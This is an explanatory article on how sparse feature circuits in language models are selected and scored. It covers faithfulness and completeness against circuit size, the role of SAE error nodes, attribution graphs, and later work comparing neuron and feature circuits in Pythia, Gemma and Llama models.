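# Faithfulness and completeness versus circuit size in sparse feature circuits

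## How a feature circuit is selected and scored

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers, called an activation, which a stack of layers updates in turn. In a transformer, the usual design, every layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out what the model computes with these numbers.

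Much of that work looks for circuits, which are subsets of the model's internal units, together with their connections, that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described one of the best-known circuits, a set of 26 attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) in the model GPT-2 small. These heads are mainly responsible for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

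One natural test of a proposed circuit is to switch off everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Another is to switch off the circuit itself and measure how much of the behaviour remains without it. Both results depend on how many units the circuit has, and a circuit that includes the whole model passes both tests without explaining anything. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore plots both results against circuit size for two small open-weight models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

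### From neurons to features

Neurons, the obvious units for a circuit, are hard to interpret because a network tends to spread one concept over many neurons and to use one neuron for several concepts. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation vector, and a neuron that serves several concepts is called polysemantic. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) describe a neuron that responds to sentences about the meaning of songs, to objects in containers and to historical dates. A list of a hundred such neurons may well locate a behaviour in the network, but it does not explain how the behaviour arises.

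A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation in other terms. For an activation vector x it gives

x = Σ f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a feature, a unit vector that the SAE has learned. The coefficient f_i(x) is that feature's activation, which is never negative and is zero for most features on most tokens. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error left after adding the features' contributions and the constant. Training minimises the size of this error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations, which keeps the number of features active at a time small.

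For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained one SAE on the embeddings and three on each of the six layers (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). Each SAE represents a vector of 512 numbers using 32,768 features. In the residual stream, an average of 54 to 108 features are active per token, depending on the layer. When human raters scored units for interpretability from 0 to 100, random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8, while the top features for one of the grammatical tasks described below scored 62.3. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they were not a random sample of readers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that some neuron-based representations are interpretable.

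The Pythia SAEs account for 83% to 99% of the variance of the activations, so the error term is not always small, and Marks and colleagues keep it. The sum above is exact, so they can replace x with the right-hand side while the model runs without changing the output. Every f_i and every ε is then a separate variable that they can overwrite or differentiate with respect to. Each feature activation at each token position becomes a node, a unit that a circuit can include or leave out. Each ε also becomes a node, as a single uninterpreted block of 512 numbers.

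### Ranking the nodes

The test behaviour is subject-verb agreement. The data consist of sentence pairs that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, so that the correct verb form differs as well. Marks and colleagues refer to the two sentences as the clean input and the patch input. There are four structures, for which Arora and colleagues list pairs like these:

| Structure | Clean input | Patch input | Correct verbs |
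|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

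The score m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb on the clean input: the log probability of the correct form minus the log probability of the wrong one. A score of 0 means indifference, and a score of 3 means that the model finds the correct form about 20 times as likely. (Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign of m but cancels out of the ratios they report.)

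A node matters for this preference if changing the node changes m. The indirect effect of a node a makes that precise:

IE(a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The "do" stands for an intervention. We run the model on the clean sentence, replace the value of the single node a with its value on the patch sentence, recompute the later layers, and measure the new score. If a feature detects plural subjects, swapping in its value from the singular sentence should push the model towards the singular verb and lower m.

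Exact indirect effects need a separate run of the model for every node. The 19 Pythia SAEs have more than 600,000 features at each token position, and although most of them are inactive in both sentences and can have no effect, far too many remain. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients. Write ∇m(a) for the slope of the score with respect to the node when the node has the value a. The cheaper estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the slope at the clean value by the size of the change:

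ÎE_atp = ∇m(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all nodes at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be inaccurate where m does not change linearly with a node's activation. For example, suppose m rises one for one with a feature's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. If the activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the patch input, the true effect is −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

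Integrated gradients repair much of this by averaging the slope over several points between the two values:

ÎE_ig = (1/N) Σ_α ∇m(α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Here N = 10, so α takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. In the invented case, four of the ten points lie on the rising part, the average slope is 0.4, and the estimate is −1.2, which is close enough to the exact effect to keep the feature. Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching did well in most places but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were clearly better there, so they used integrated gradients. This method takes more computation, which grows with N and also with the depth of the network, because two nodes cannot share a run when one feeds into the other.

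The circuit includes each node whose estimated effect, averaged over the sentence pairs, has an absolute value above a threshold, T_N. Since the sentences of one structure share a template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. A similar calculation with its own threshold selects the connections. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, a threshold of 0.1 leaves 86 nodes.

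Lowering T_N can only add nodes, so a sweep over thresholds yields a nested series of circuits. Each circuit's score gives one point on a curve. The ranking of nodes stays fixed throughout and is based on changing one node at a time in an otherwise intact model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) caution in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that effects estimated this way may poorly predict what happens when many components are removed together, as they are in the scoring step.

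### Faithfulness and completeness

To score a circuit C, Marks and colleagues run the model with every node outside C mean-ablated. Each ablated node is set to its average value over the dataset, computed separately for each token position. Wang and colleagues point out that zero, a simpler replacement value, is arbitrary, and that later parts of a network may rely on the average as a built-in constant. Mean ablation removes what varies from sentence to sentence, such as whether the subject is plural, and preserves what all the sentences share.

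Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers ablate. They concluded that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. Hanna and Mueller defend zero ablation for SAE features because, they argue, a feature is active only when the activation departs from its mean. Scores from the two procedures are not directly comparable.

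Let m(C) be the average score with only the circuit intact, m(M) the average score of the full model, and m(∅) the score of the empty circuit, with every node ablated. The empty circuit shows what the model prefers when it knows what kind of sentence it is dealing with but nothing about the particular one. Then

faithfulness of C = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Completeness is the same ratio for everything the circuit leaves out, the complement M \ C:

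completeness of C = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The name "completeness" is a little misleading because the ideal value is 0. A high value means that the rest of the model can perform the task without the circuit.

As an invented example, let m(M) = 3.0, m(∅) = 0.2, m(C) = 1.8 and m(M \ C) = 0.5. The full model gains 2.8 over the empty circuit. The circuit alone gains 1.6, so its faithfulness is 1.6 / 2.8 = 0.57. The complement gains 0.3, so completeness is 0.3 / 2.8 = 0.11.

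Marks and colleagues compute faithfulness and completeness on sentence pairs that they did not use to select the circuit. They also leave the first third of the circuit out of the evaluation. Early nodes mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences use different words from the discovery sentences, so including those nodes would make the circuit score worse for reasons that have little to do with agreement.

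### Why the two numbers do not add up to 1

In the invented example, 0.57 and 0.11 add up to 0.68. The sum has to be 1 only if every node adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others, so the missing 0.32 need not be a mistake. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use terms from logic to classify the other ways nodes can combine. Suppose two units, A and B, feed a third, and the circuit contains A but not B.

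- With an ADDER gate, the effects of A and B simply add. If each supplies half, faithfulness is 0.5 and completeness is 0.5.
- With an OR gate, either unit is enough and the other is a backup. The circuit works alone, and so does its complement: faithfulness 1, completeness 1.
- With an AND gate, the third unit needs both. Neither side works alone, and both numbers are 0.

A sum below 1, as in the example, suggests that the circuit and the rest of the model achieve something together that neither achieves alone, while a sum above 1 suggests backups. A real network can contain both, and they may cancel, so a sum of 1 does not prove that the effects are additive.

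The selection also misses backups. If A and B can each fully replace the other, overwriting either one alone changes nothing, so both have indirect effects close to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient estimates of this kind miss OR gates altogether. With an AND gate, removing any one of the units it joins breaks the behaviour. A very small circuit can therefore reach a completeness near 0 while its faithfulness is still poor, so a good completeness score does not show that a circuit is faithful.

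The ratios can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. Some nodes work against the behaviour, for instance by promoting the wrong verb, and a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. With m(C) = 3.6 in the invented example, faithfulness would be 3.4 / 2.8 = 1.21. The value is negative if a set of nodes favours the wrong verb more than the empty circuit does. The selection rule uses absolute values, so it can include opposing nodes, but a high threshold may leave them out while keeping helpful ones.

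Hanna and Mueller found faithfulness scores far from 1 for garden-path sentences, which readers tend to parse wrongly at first. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits one reading and "was" fits the other, and the score is the model's preference between them. Their Pythia-70M circuit for this structure had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. For a second structure ("The guitarist knew the song"), a circuit of 155 features had a faithfulness of only 0.20. They think the first circuit probably scored 3.48 because it lacks many important features favouring the comma. When they lowered the threshold, faithfulness approached 1, though not steadily. Their formula may also have contributed. It averages the ratio over sentences, whereas Marks and colleagues divide one average by another, and a sentence on which the full and empty models barely differ can produce a very large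 ratio.

### The stricter criterion of Wang and colleagues

Completeness had a stricter meaning before Marks and colleagues used the word. Wang and colleagues knocked out three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output. The score fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over. A circuit that leaves out those backups can be faithful and still misdescribe how the model works.

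Their criterion therefore asks the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where F is the average score for the correct name over the other name. If K is empty, this compares the intact circuit with the intact model, which is a test of faithfulness. If K is the whole circuit, it compares the empty circuit with the complement, which is the completeness of Marks and colleagues before they divide by the full model's gain. So their test is one case out of very many: 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, even before one distinguishes token positions.

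Wang's criterion also covers removing only part of a circuit, so it can expose missing features that the simpler test overlooks. Suppose feature A detects a plural subject and passes this to feature B, which promotes the plural verb. The circuit contains A and B but omits A′, a backup for A that also works through B. The circuit performs the task alone, so faithfulness is 1. Removing both A and B stops the behaviour, because A′ depends on B, so completeness is 0, the ideal score. But if only A is removed, the model still performs the task through A′ while the circuit fails, which reveals the missing backup.

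Wang and colleagues could not check every subset either, so they tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets from a greedy search for the largest discrepancy. Their circuit looked faithful, with a score within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, and the discrepancies were small for the random subsets and the classes. But the greedy search found subsets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the correct name, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, yet random subsets were enough to show it was incomplete.

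The result thus depends on how thoroughly one searches the subsets, and a small sample may give an unreliable answer. Chen and colleagues therefore use the simpler test of removing the whole circuit, which gives one definite number and requires little enough compute to repeat at every threshold.

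## The original curves and the role of error nodes

Marks and colleagues plotted faithfulness and completeness against circuit size for the four agreement structures in each model, using sentence pairs they had held out when selecting the circuits. Averaged over the structures, about 100 nodes recover most of the score in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. When they used neurons instead of features, recovering half the score took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and about 50,000 in Gemma.

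Readers cannot check the last value, at 50,000 nodes, against the published plot because its axis for Gemma has no label beyond 30,000. The value may come from runs outside the plotted range or from extending the line, so it is safest to treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

A hundred nodes would be about 1% of the features active on a six-token sentence such as "The athlete that the managers like". The averages for the 19 Pythia SAEs add up to about 1,860 active features per token on ordinary text, or roughly 11,000 for six tokens.

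However, the test skips the first third of each circuit. Marks and colleagues describe this step in an earlier version of the paper, which covered only Pythia, as measuring faithfulness from layer 2 onwards. Layers 0 and 1 presumably run as normal, so the curve shows how few nodes the other four layers need once the model has processed the individual words. A circuit that also had to do this processing would need more nodes.

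The completeness curves fall very quickly. Ablating a few nodes from a feature circuit eliminates the model's preference for the correct verb, whereas the same effect requires ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Breaking the behaviour therefore takes far fewer features than sustaining it, as with the AND gates described earlier.

### The circuits that people annotated

The curves show how many nodes a circuit has, but not what those nodes do. Marks and colleagues had to inspect the nodes one by one to find out, so they wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand. For agreement across a relative clause, they tuned the threshold to get a faithfulness just above 0.2. This left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21.

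In the labelled circuits for both models, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and this information then takes two routes. One leads to features that promote matching verb forms in general. On the other, features that detect the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases help move the information to the end of the clause, where the verb has to come. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase with a plural head noun, but not on a singular phrase inside it. The circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features with the labelled circuits, so each model seems to handle prepositional phrases and relative clauses in much the same way.

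But a faithfulness of 0.21 is low. If the full model gives the correct verb odds of 20 to 1 and the empty circuit gives even odds, a faithfulness of 0.21 corresponds to odds of about 1.9 to 1, and 0.5 to about 4.5 to 1, because the score is logarithmic. The annotated circuit favors the correct verb, but most of the preference depends on nodes that nobody labelled. People also cannot interpret all of the 86 or 223 nodes. Some are error nodes, which Marks and colleagues could label only by their position in the diagram. In Gemma, they also did not annotate some features that respond mainly to the marker at the beginning of a text. These features can have large effects but no clear meaning.

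The annotated Pythia circuit has 86 nodes and recovers a fifth of the behaviour, while about 100 nodes recover most of it on average across four structures. These structures differ in length: "The parents" has two tokens and "The athlete that the managers like" has six. The same feature at two positions counts as two nodes, so the longer structure probably needs more nodes for the same score. The annotated circuit also contains nodes from the embeddings and the first layers, which add to its size but not to its score, because the score excludes those layers. For the longer structure, the annotated circuit therefore probably needs more additional nodes to recover most of the behaviour than the difference between 86 and 100 suggests.

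A circuit can be useful without recovering all of a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. The Pythia circuit for this classifier had 67 features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, for example because they responded to gendered words. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on a gender-balanced test set from 62% to 88%. Retraining the classifier on the same biased data, with the features still ablated, raised it to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. In Gemma, ablation alone helped less (68% to 76%), but retraining then raised accuracy to 95%. Removing the unwanted signal only required finding the features that carried it. Explaining how a model chooses a verb requires recovering more of its behavior, and a circuit with a faithfulness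 of 0.21 leaves most of that behavior unexplained.

### What happens without the error nodes

The headline figures of 100 and 500 nodes come from circuits that can include error nodes. An error node counts as one node, just as a single feature does, although in Pythia it consists of 512 numbers. Three error nodes contain 1,536 numbers, about as many as there are neurons in the neuron circuit that recovers half of Pythia's score. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they plot two more curves, one for circuits without any error nodes and one for circuits without error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs.

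Removing the attention and MLP error nodes does limited damage, but removing the residual-stream error nodes as well severely disrupts the model and lowers the maximum the curve can reach, however many features the circuit contains.

The residual stream is the only channel from one layer to the next, so if the SAE at layer 3 misses some information and the circuit excludes the error node, layers 4 and 5 never receive that information. The SAE at layer 4 then gets a distorted input and adds its own error. An MLP output, by contrast, is only one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so if its SAE misses part of it, the other terms still pass through.

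The measurements that Marks and colleagues report for the Pythia SAEs bear this out. They replaced the activation at one place at a time with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose on ordinary text. (The loss is the negative log probability of the token that actually came next.)

| Place of the SAE | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
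| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

The residual-stream SAEs reconstruct their activations about as well as the attention SAEs do, yet their errors increase the loss roughly ten times as much. A rise of 0.55 means that the probability of the right token typically falls by about 40%. That is the damage from one SAE, while the curve without error nodes includes the damage from every scored layer at once.

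The error nodes do not do the task by themselves. Removing a few features eliminates the behaviour even when all the error nodes stay in place. Features and error nodes depend on each other here, and only the features are interpretable.

### The dispute over error nodes

Error nodes also create an incentive to use worse SAEs, according to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report. Without error nodes, all the information passing through an SAE has to go through its features, so a better SAE gives a more faithful circuit of the same size. With error nodes, a worse SAE leaves more of the activation in ε, which still counts as one node. The circuit then needs fewer nodes for the same faithfulness, so the worse SAE looks better on a plot of faithfulness against size.

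Suppose the SAEs' features never activated, so that ε contained everything except the constant b. Pythia has 19 error nodes per token position, or 114 for a six-token sentence. A circuit of these 114 nodes would reproduce the model exactly, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, but it would explain nothing. It would also be close in size to the 100-node circuit of the headline result. The real SAEs are far better than this, since removing a few of their features affects the model's behavior. But the faithfulness curve with error nodes could not, by itself, distinguish them from SAEs whose features never activate.

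Marks and colleagues still have a good reason to keep the error nodes. With them, the decomposition is exact, so a circuit describes the model that people actually use. Discarding ε damages the model heavily, as their own curve without error nodes shows. Keeping it separates the behaviour that the features explain from the part that the SAEs have not yet captured, and shows where that part is. Marks and colleagues treat training better SAEs as a separate problem, on which others are making progress.

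In the earlier version, Marks and colleagues also "generally noticed" that with better SAEs, error nodes accounted for a smaller proportion of the total effect, and they suggested using this proportion to measure SAE quality. It would certainly reveal the extreme case above, where it would be 100%. However, the observation is informal, and their circuit diagrams show the effect of each group of nodes only as shading. Printing the proportion next to each point on the curve would have answered much of the objection. Error nodes belong in the analysis, but a node count that includes them is a poor way to compare SAEs.

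The Gemma 9B post leaves out error nodes. It puts SAEs only on the residual stream, four of them about ten layers apart, so the model loses information at four places instead of at every layer. This also takes much less compute, since three SAEs per layer would mean 240 for the 80-layer Llama-70B. The post replaces the ranking of single nodes with a learned mask. The mask has one on/off switch per feature, and the switches are trained jointly until a small circuit matches the full model's score. Joint training should help because a threshold can keep a feature but drop the later features it acts through.

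The masks gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients at the same size on every task tested, but the margin was smaller for agreement across a relative clause. One circuit reached a faithfulness of 95% with fewer than 20 features. On a task about Python dictionaries, where the model has to predict either a value or an error message, integrated gradients never recovered half of the score. Faithfulness here is the circuit's performance divided by the model's, apparently without subtracting the empty circuit's, so the percentages match those of Marks and colleagues only where the empty circuit scores about 0.

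They also checked whether the model uses the features that the mask selects, which training for faithfulness alone does not guarantee. Removing their whole 55-node agreement circuit reduced the full model's score to 0. They then removed five random subsets of 14 nodes from both the circuit and the model, in a small version of the test by Wang and colleagues. Many of the results were similar for the circuit and the model, though a greedy search might have found larger differences.

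The dictionary circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated tokens, which suggested that the model decides whether a key exists by checking whether the name has occurred before. A test of this idea used a dictionary in which the name "Ethan" was a value and not a key. Looking up "Ethan" should produce an error message, but the model gave the first word of that message a probability of only 8%, and gave 66% to the digit 1.

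The drawback is that most layers have no SAE. A commenter on the post objected that an SAE on the final layer alone would recover the model's behaviour almost perfectly but give almost no insight into how the model computed the final features. The authors agreed that their circuits may miss how and when the model computes something, but argued that it is still useful to know which representations matter at a few bottlenecks. Their approach still leaves some of the computation unexplained, partly in the ten or so layers between one SAE and the next, whereas in the circuits of Marks and colleagues the unexplained part is in the error nodes.

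### Replacement and completeness in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, keeps the error nodes and introduces scores that penalize them. The paper draws attribution graphs, which show how a model arrives at its next token on a single prompt. Instead of SAEs, it uses transcoders, which use sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. In the paper's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

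A model that runs on transcoder features alone only roughly copies the original model. With the largest transcoder tested on an 18-layer model, the copy chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easier prompts by using only those the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The attribution graph for a prompt is therefore built from a copy that adds the reconstruction errors back as fixed values and freezes the attention patterns, which makes it match the original exactly on that prompt.

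Marks and colleagues compute edges into their error nodes, so one can at least investigate what drives them. In an attribution graph, each error becomes a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so its causes can't be traced. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and it was impossible to trace what had triggered the refusal.

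Two scores measure how much of a graph the errors account for. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. The scores are then

- completeness: the share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the output more
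- replacement: the share of the output's total influence that comes from the input tokens along paths without any error node.

The ideal score is 1 for both completeness and replacement. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature B and 20% from an error node. B gets 80% from feature A, A gets 80% from a word in the prompt, and error nodes supply the other 20% each time. Every node has 80% of its input accounted for, so completeness is 0.8. Only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 of the influence runs from the word to the output, so replacement is 0.51.

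Longer paths lower the replacement score even when completeness hardly changes. On one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while ordinary per-layer transcoders had 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, roughly matching the replacement scores, so path length could explain most of the gap between them.

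Ameisen and colleagues use "completeness" for a different quantity than Marks and colleagues do. Marks and colleagues remove a circuit and run the model again, and they want a value near 0. Ameisen and colleagues compute their score without removing anything. They add up influences in a graph of one prompt, with attention held fixed, so a good score is near 1.

They do have a counterpart to the faithfulness curve. Full graphs are too large to read, so they prune the less influential nodes and count whatever they prune as error. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, stronger pruning gave these results:

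| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

These values cannot be compared with the faithfulness of 0.21 for 86 nodes, although they look much better. Partial explanations raise the completeness score, and the score covers a single prompt, whereas the circuit of Marks and colleagues was tested on new sentences with everything else ablated.

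More recent transcoders score higher or cover larger open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training them, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger Qwen3-8B and lets the number of active features vary by layer. Compared with a fixed number per layer, this reduced the unexplained variance from 27.6% to 27.1%, and the paper also reports higher replacement and completeness scores.

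These scores improve when the dictionary of features improves, which the Gemma 9B post found was not true of faithfulness per node. But an attribution graph can also use MLP neurons as its units, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that the full set of neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because neurons reproduce the MLP output exactly and leave no error. The score therefore measures how much is missing from a graph, and people have to judge separately whether they can understand its units.

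## Feature circuits and neuron circuits in larger models

In the Gemma-2-2B results of Marks and colleagues, neuron circuits were roughly 100 times larger than feature circuits and still recovered less of the score, which made neurons look like poor units for a circuit. Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and recovered nearly the whole score with about 200 neurons. They changed which values they counted as neurons and how they ranked them.

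The rest of the procedure was similar to the original. For each of the four structures, they selected circuits on 300 sentence pairs and scored them on 40 others, again with mean ablation. Their features came from a public collection of SAEs for this model, each with eight times as many features as its input vector has dimensions. The feature circuits could again include error nodes, which gave them an advantage over the neuron circuits.

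### Activations instead of outputs

An MLP block in Llama multiplies its input by each of two weight matrices, which gives two vectors of 14,336 numbers. It passes one of them through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero, and then multiplies the two vectors entry by entry to get the MLP activations. A third matrix, the down projection, turns these into the MLP output, a vector of 4,096 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream.

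Marks and colleagues built their neuron circuits from coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, not from MLP activations. Each coordinate of an MLP output mixes all the activations. Suppose one activation detects plural subjects. When active, it adds a fixed direction to the output, usually with non-zero entries in nearly all 4,096 coordinates. A circuit of activations captures this detector with one node, while a circuit of output coordinates may need hundreds or thousands.

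Arora and colleagues suspect that activations work better because they form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives the individual coordinates a special role. Rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so nothing ties a concept to a single output coordinate. SiLU acts on each entry separately, so adjusting the weights generally can't compensate for a rotation inside the MLP block, and training can favor aligning useful distinctions with single activations.

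Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates at the same faithfulness, although Llama has 3.5 times as many activations as output coordinates. The estimated effects of the activations were more unequal, with more extreme values, so the top-ranked activations accounted for more of the behaviour. They were also spread over the model's whole depth, whereas the top output coordinates were almost all in the last two layers. A circuit confined to those layers could hardly explain how information about the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb.

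With integrated gradients as the ranking method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than feature circuits.

### Ranking by relevance patching

The second change closed that gap. Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the form of attribution patching (a slope times the change in a node's value) but takes the slope from a simplified copy of the model. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from an older technique for explaining neural networks, and Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time. The copy freezes the nonlinear steps at the values they take on the clean sentence:

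- SiLU multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that factor as a constant.
- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, and RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- RelP also holds the attention weights fixed, so information still flows between positions but the pattern of the flow cannot change.
- Where the MLP block multiplies two vectors that both depend on its input, RelP halves the slope.

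The halving prevents double counting. If the two factors are 2x and 3x, their product is 6x². At x = 1 the product is 6 but its slope is 12, so multiplying slope by input would give 12, twice the unit's contribution.

In the invented example from the discussion of attribution patching, the score stops rising once a feature's activation reaches 1. Moving the activation from 3 to 0 changes the score by −1, an effect that attribution patching missed and integrated gradients overestimated. With the nonlinearity frozen, as in RelP, the score is a third of the activation, so the estimate is 1/3 × (0 − 3) = −1, which is correct. For a patch value of 2, the estimate is −1/3 but the true effect is 0. RelP is therefore still an approximation, but it does not overlook a node just because the curve is flat at the clean value.

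RelP also takes less compute than integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues used one backward pass for RelP and ten for integrated gradients. They used the frozen copy of the model only to rank nodes and scored every circuit in the original model.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 MLP activations had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four structures. Llama has about 2.75 million MLP activations on a six-token sentence, so these circuits used fewer than one in 10,000. RelP also improved the circuits built from MLP outputs and from residual-stream coordinates. It helped circuits of features on the MLP outputs only slightly, and didn't help those of features on the residual stream. Integrated gradients had therefore understated the performance of neuron circuits more than that of feature circuits, and part of the original gap between them came from the ranking method.

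Activations also kept their advantage over other neurons when Arora and colleagues ranked nodes without patch sentences, by comparing each activation with zero. Most real text has no natural counterpart that differs in one word, so a method that needs such pairs would be of little use outside templates.

They also ran the comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Circuits built from activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs in the 2B model, and substantially smaller in the 9B model. The claim about features is weaker for these models, with activations said to "approach" the SAEs in the 2B model and "remain competitive" in the 9B model. Another comparison in Gemma-2-2B, described below, found that feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, so the Llama result may not fully hold for Gemma.

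### The same ranking on the original model

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on Pythia-70M with the SAEs that Marks and colleagues had trained, using three of the four structures and omitting the simple one. Feature circuits ranked by RelP were about as faithful as those ranked by ten-step integrated gradients. Neuron circuits improved somewhat, but the gap between them and feature circuits remained, with about the same node counts as in the original curves.

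They built their neuron circuits the way Marks and colleagues had, so this nearly tested the better ranking without the change of units. The better ranking alone improved the neuron circuits only a little. In Llama, too, the change of units made a difference of a factor of about 100, and RelP then closed a much smaller remaining gap. But these are different models, and no experiment has yet compared MLP activations in Pythia-70M, ranked by RelP, with the original features.

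RelP's advantage over plain attribution patching is clearer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with the exact effects of changing each component on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, and RelP's users have to choose suitable freezing rules for each architecture.

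Gradient estimates also miss some effects in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k features with the highest scores at each position (16 of 32,768 in a public set for Pythia-70M) and set the others to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of these SAEs and found that in 74% to 89% of cases, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE kept. A first-order estimate assumes that the selection stays fixed, so it misses features that enter or drop out. Li tried to correct for this by predicting the new selection and writing the result back into the model, but on subject-verb agreement this nearly doubled the error in the predicted verb preference. The problem is small for ReLU SAEs, the type that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia, because their features fade to zero gradually.

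### Attention keeps running

The 200-neuron figure covers less of the model than the 500-node figure for Gemma-2-2B. Arora and colleagues ablate the nodes outside the circuit and let everything else compute as usual. If only MLP activations are nodes, the attention blocks still process the real sentence, both in the circuit and in the empty circuit used as the baseline.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the full model scores 3.0 and that attention alone, with every MLP activation set to its average, scores 1.0. A circuit that scores 2.9 then has a faithfulness of (2.9 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.95. The chosen neurons supply 95% of what the MLP blocks add to the score, but this figure doesn't describe how the attention blocks supply the rest of the model's score.

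The neurons also depend on attention for their input. In agreement across a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, the subject is several words before the verb, and only attention can move information between positions. If the researchers ablated the attention outputs too, the same 200 neurons would probably recover almost nothing on those two structures. In the other two structures, the subject is the last word before the verb, so the neurons depend less on attention.

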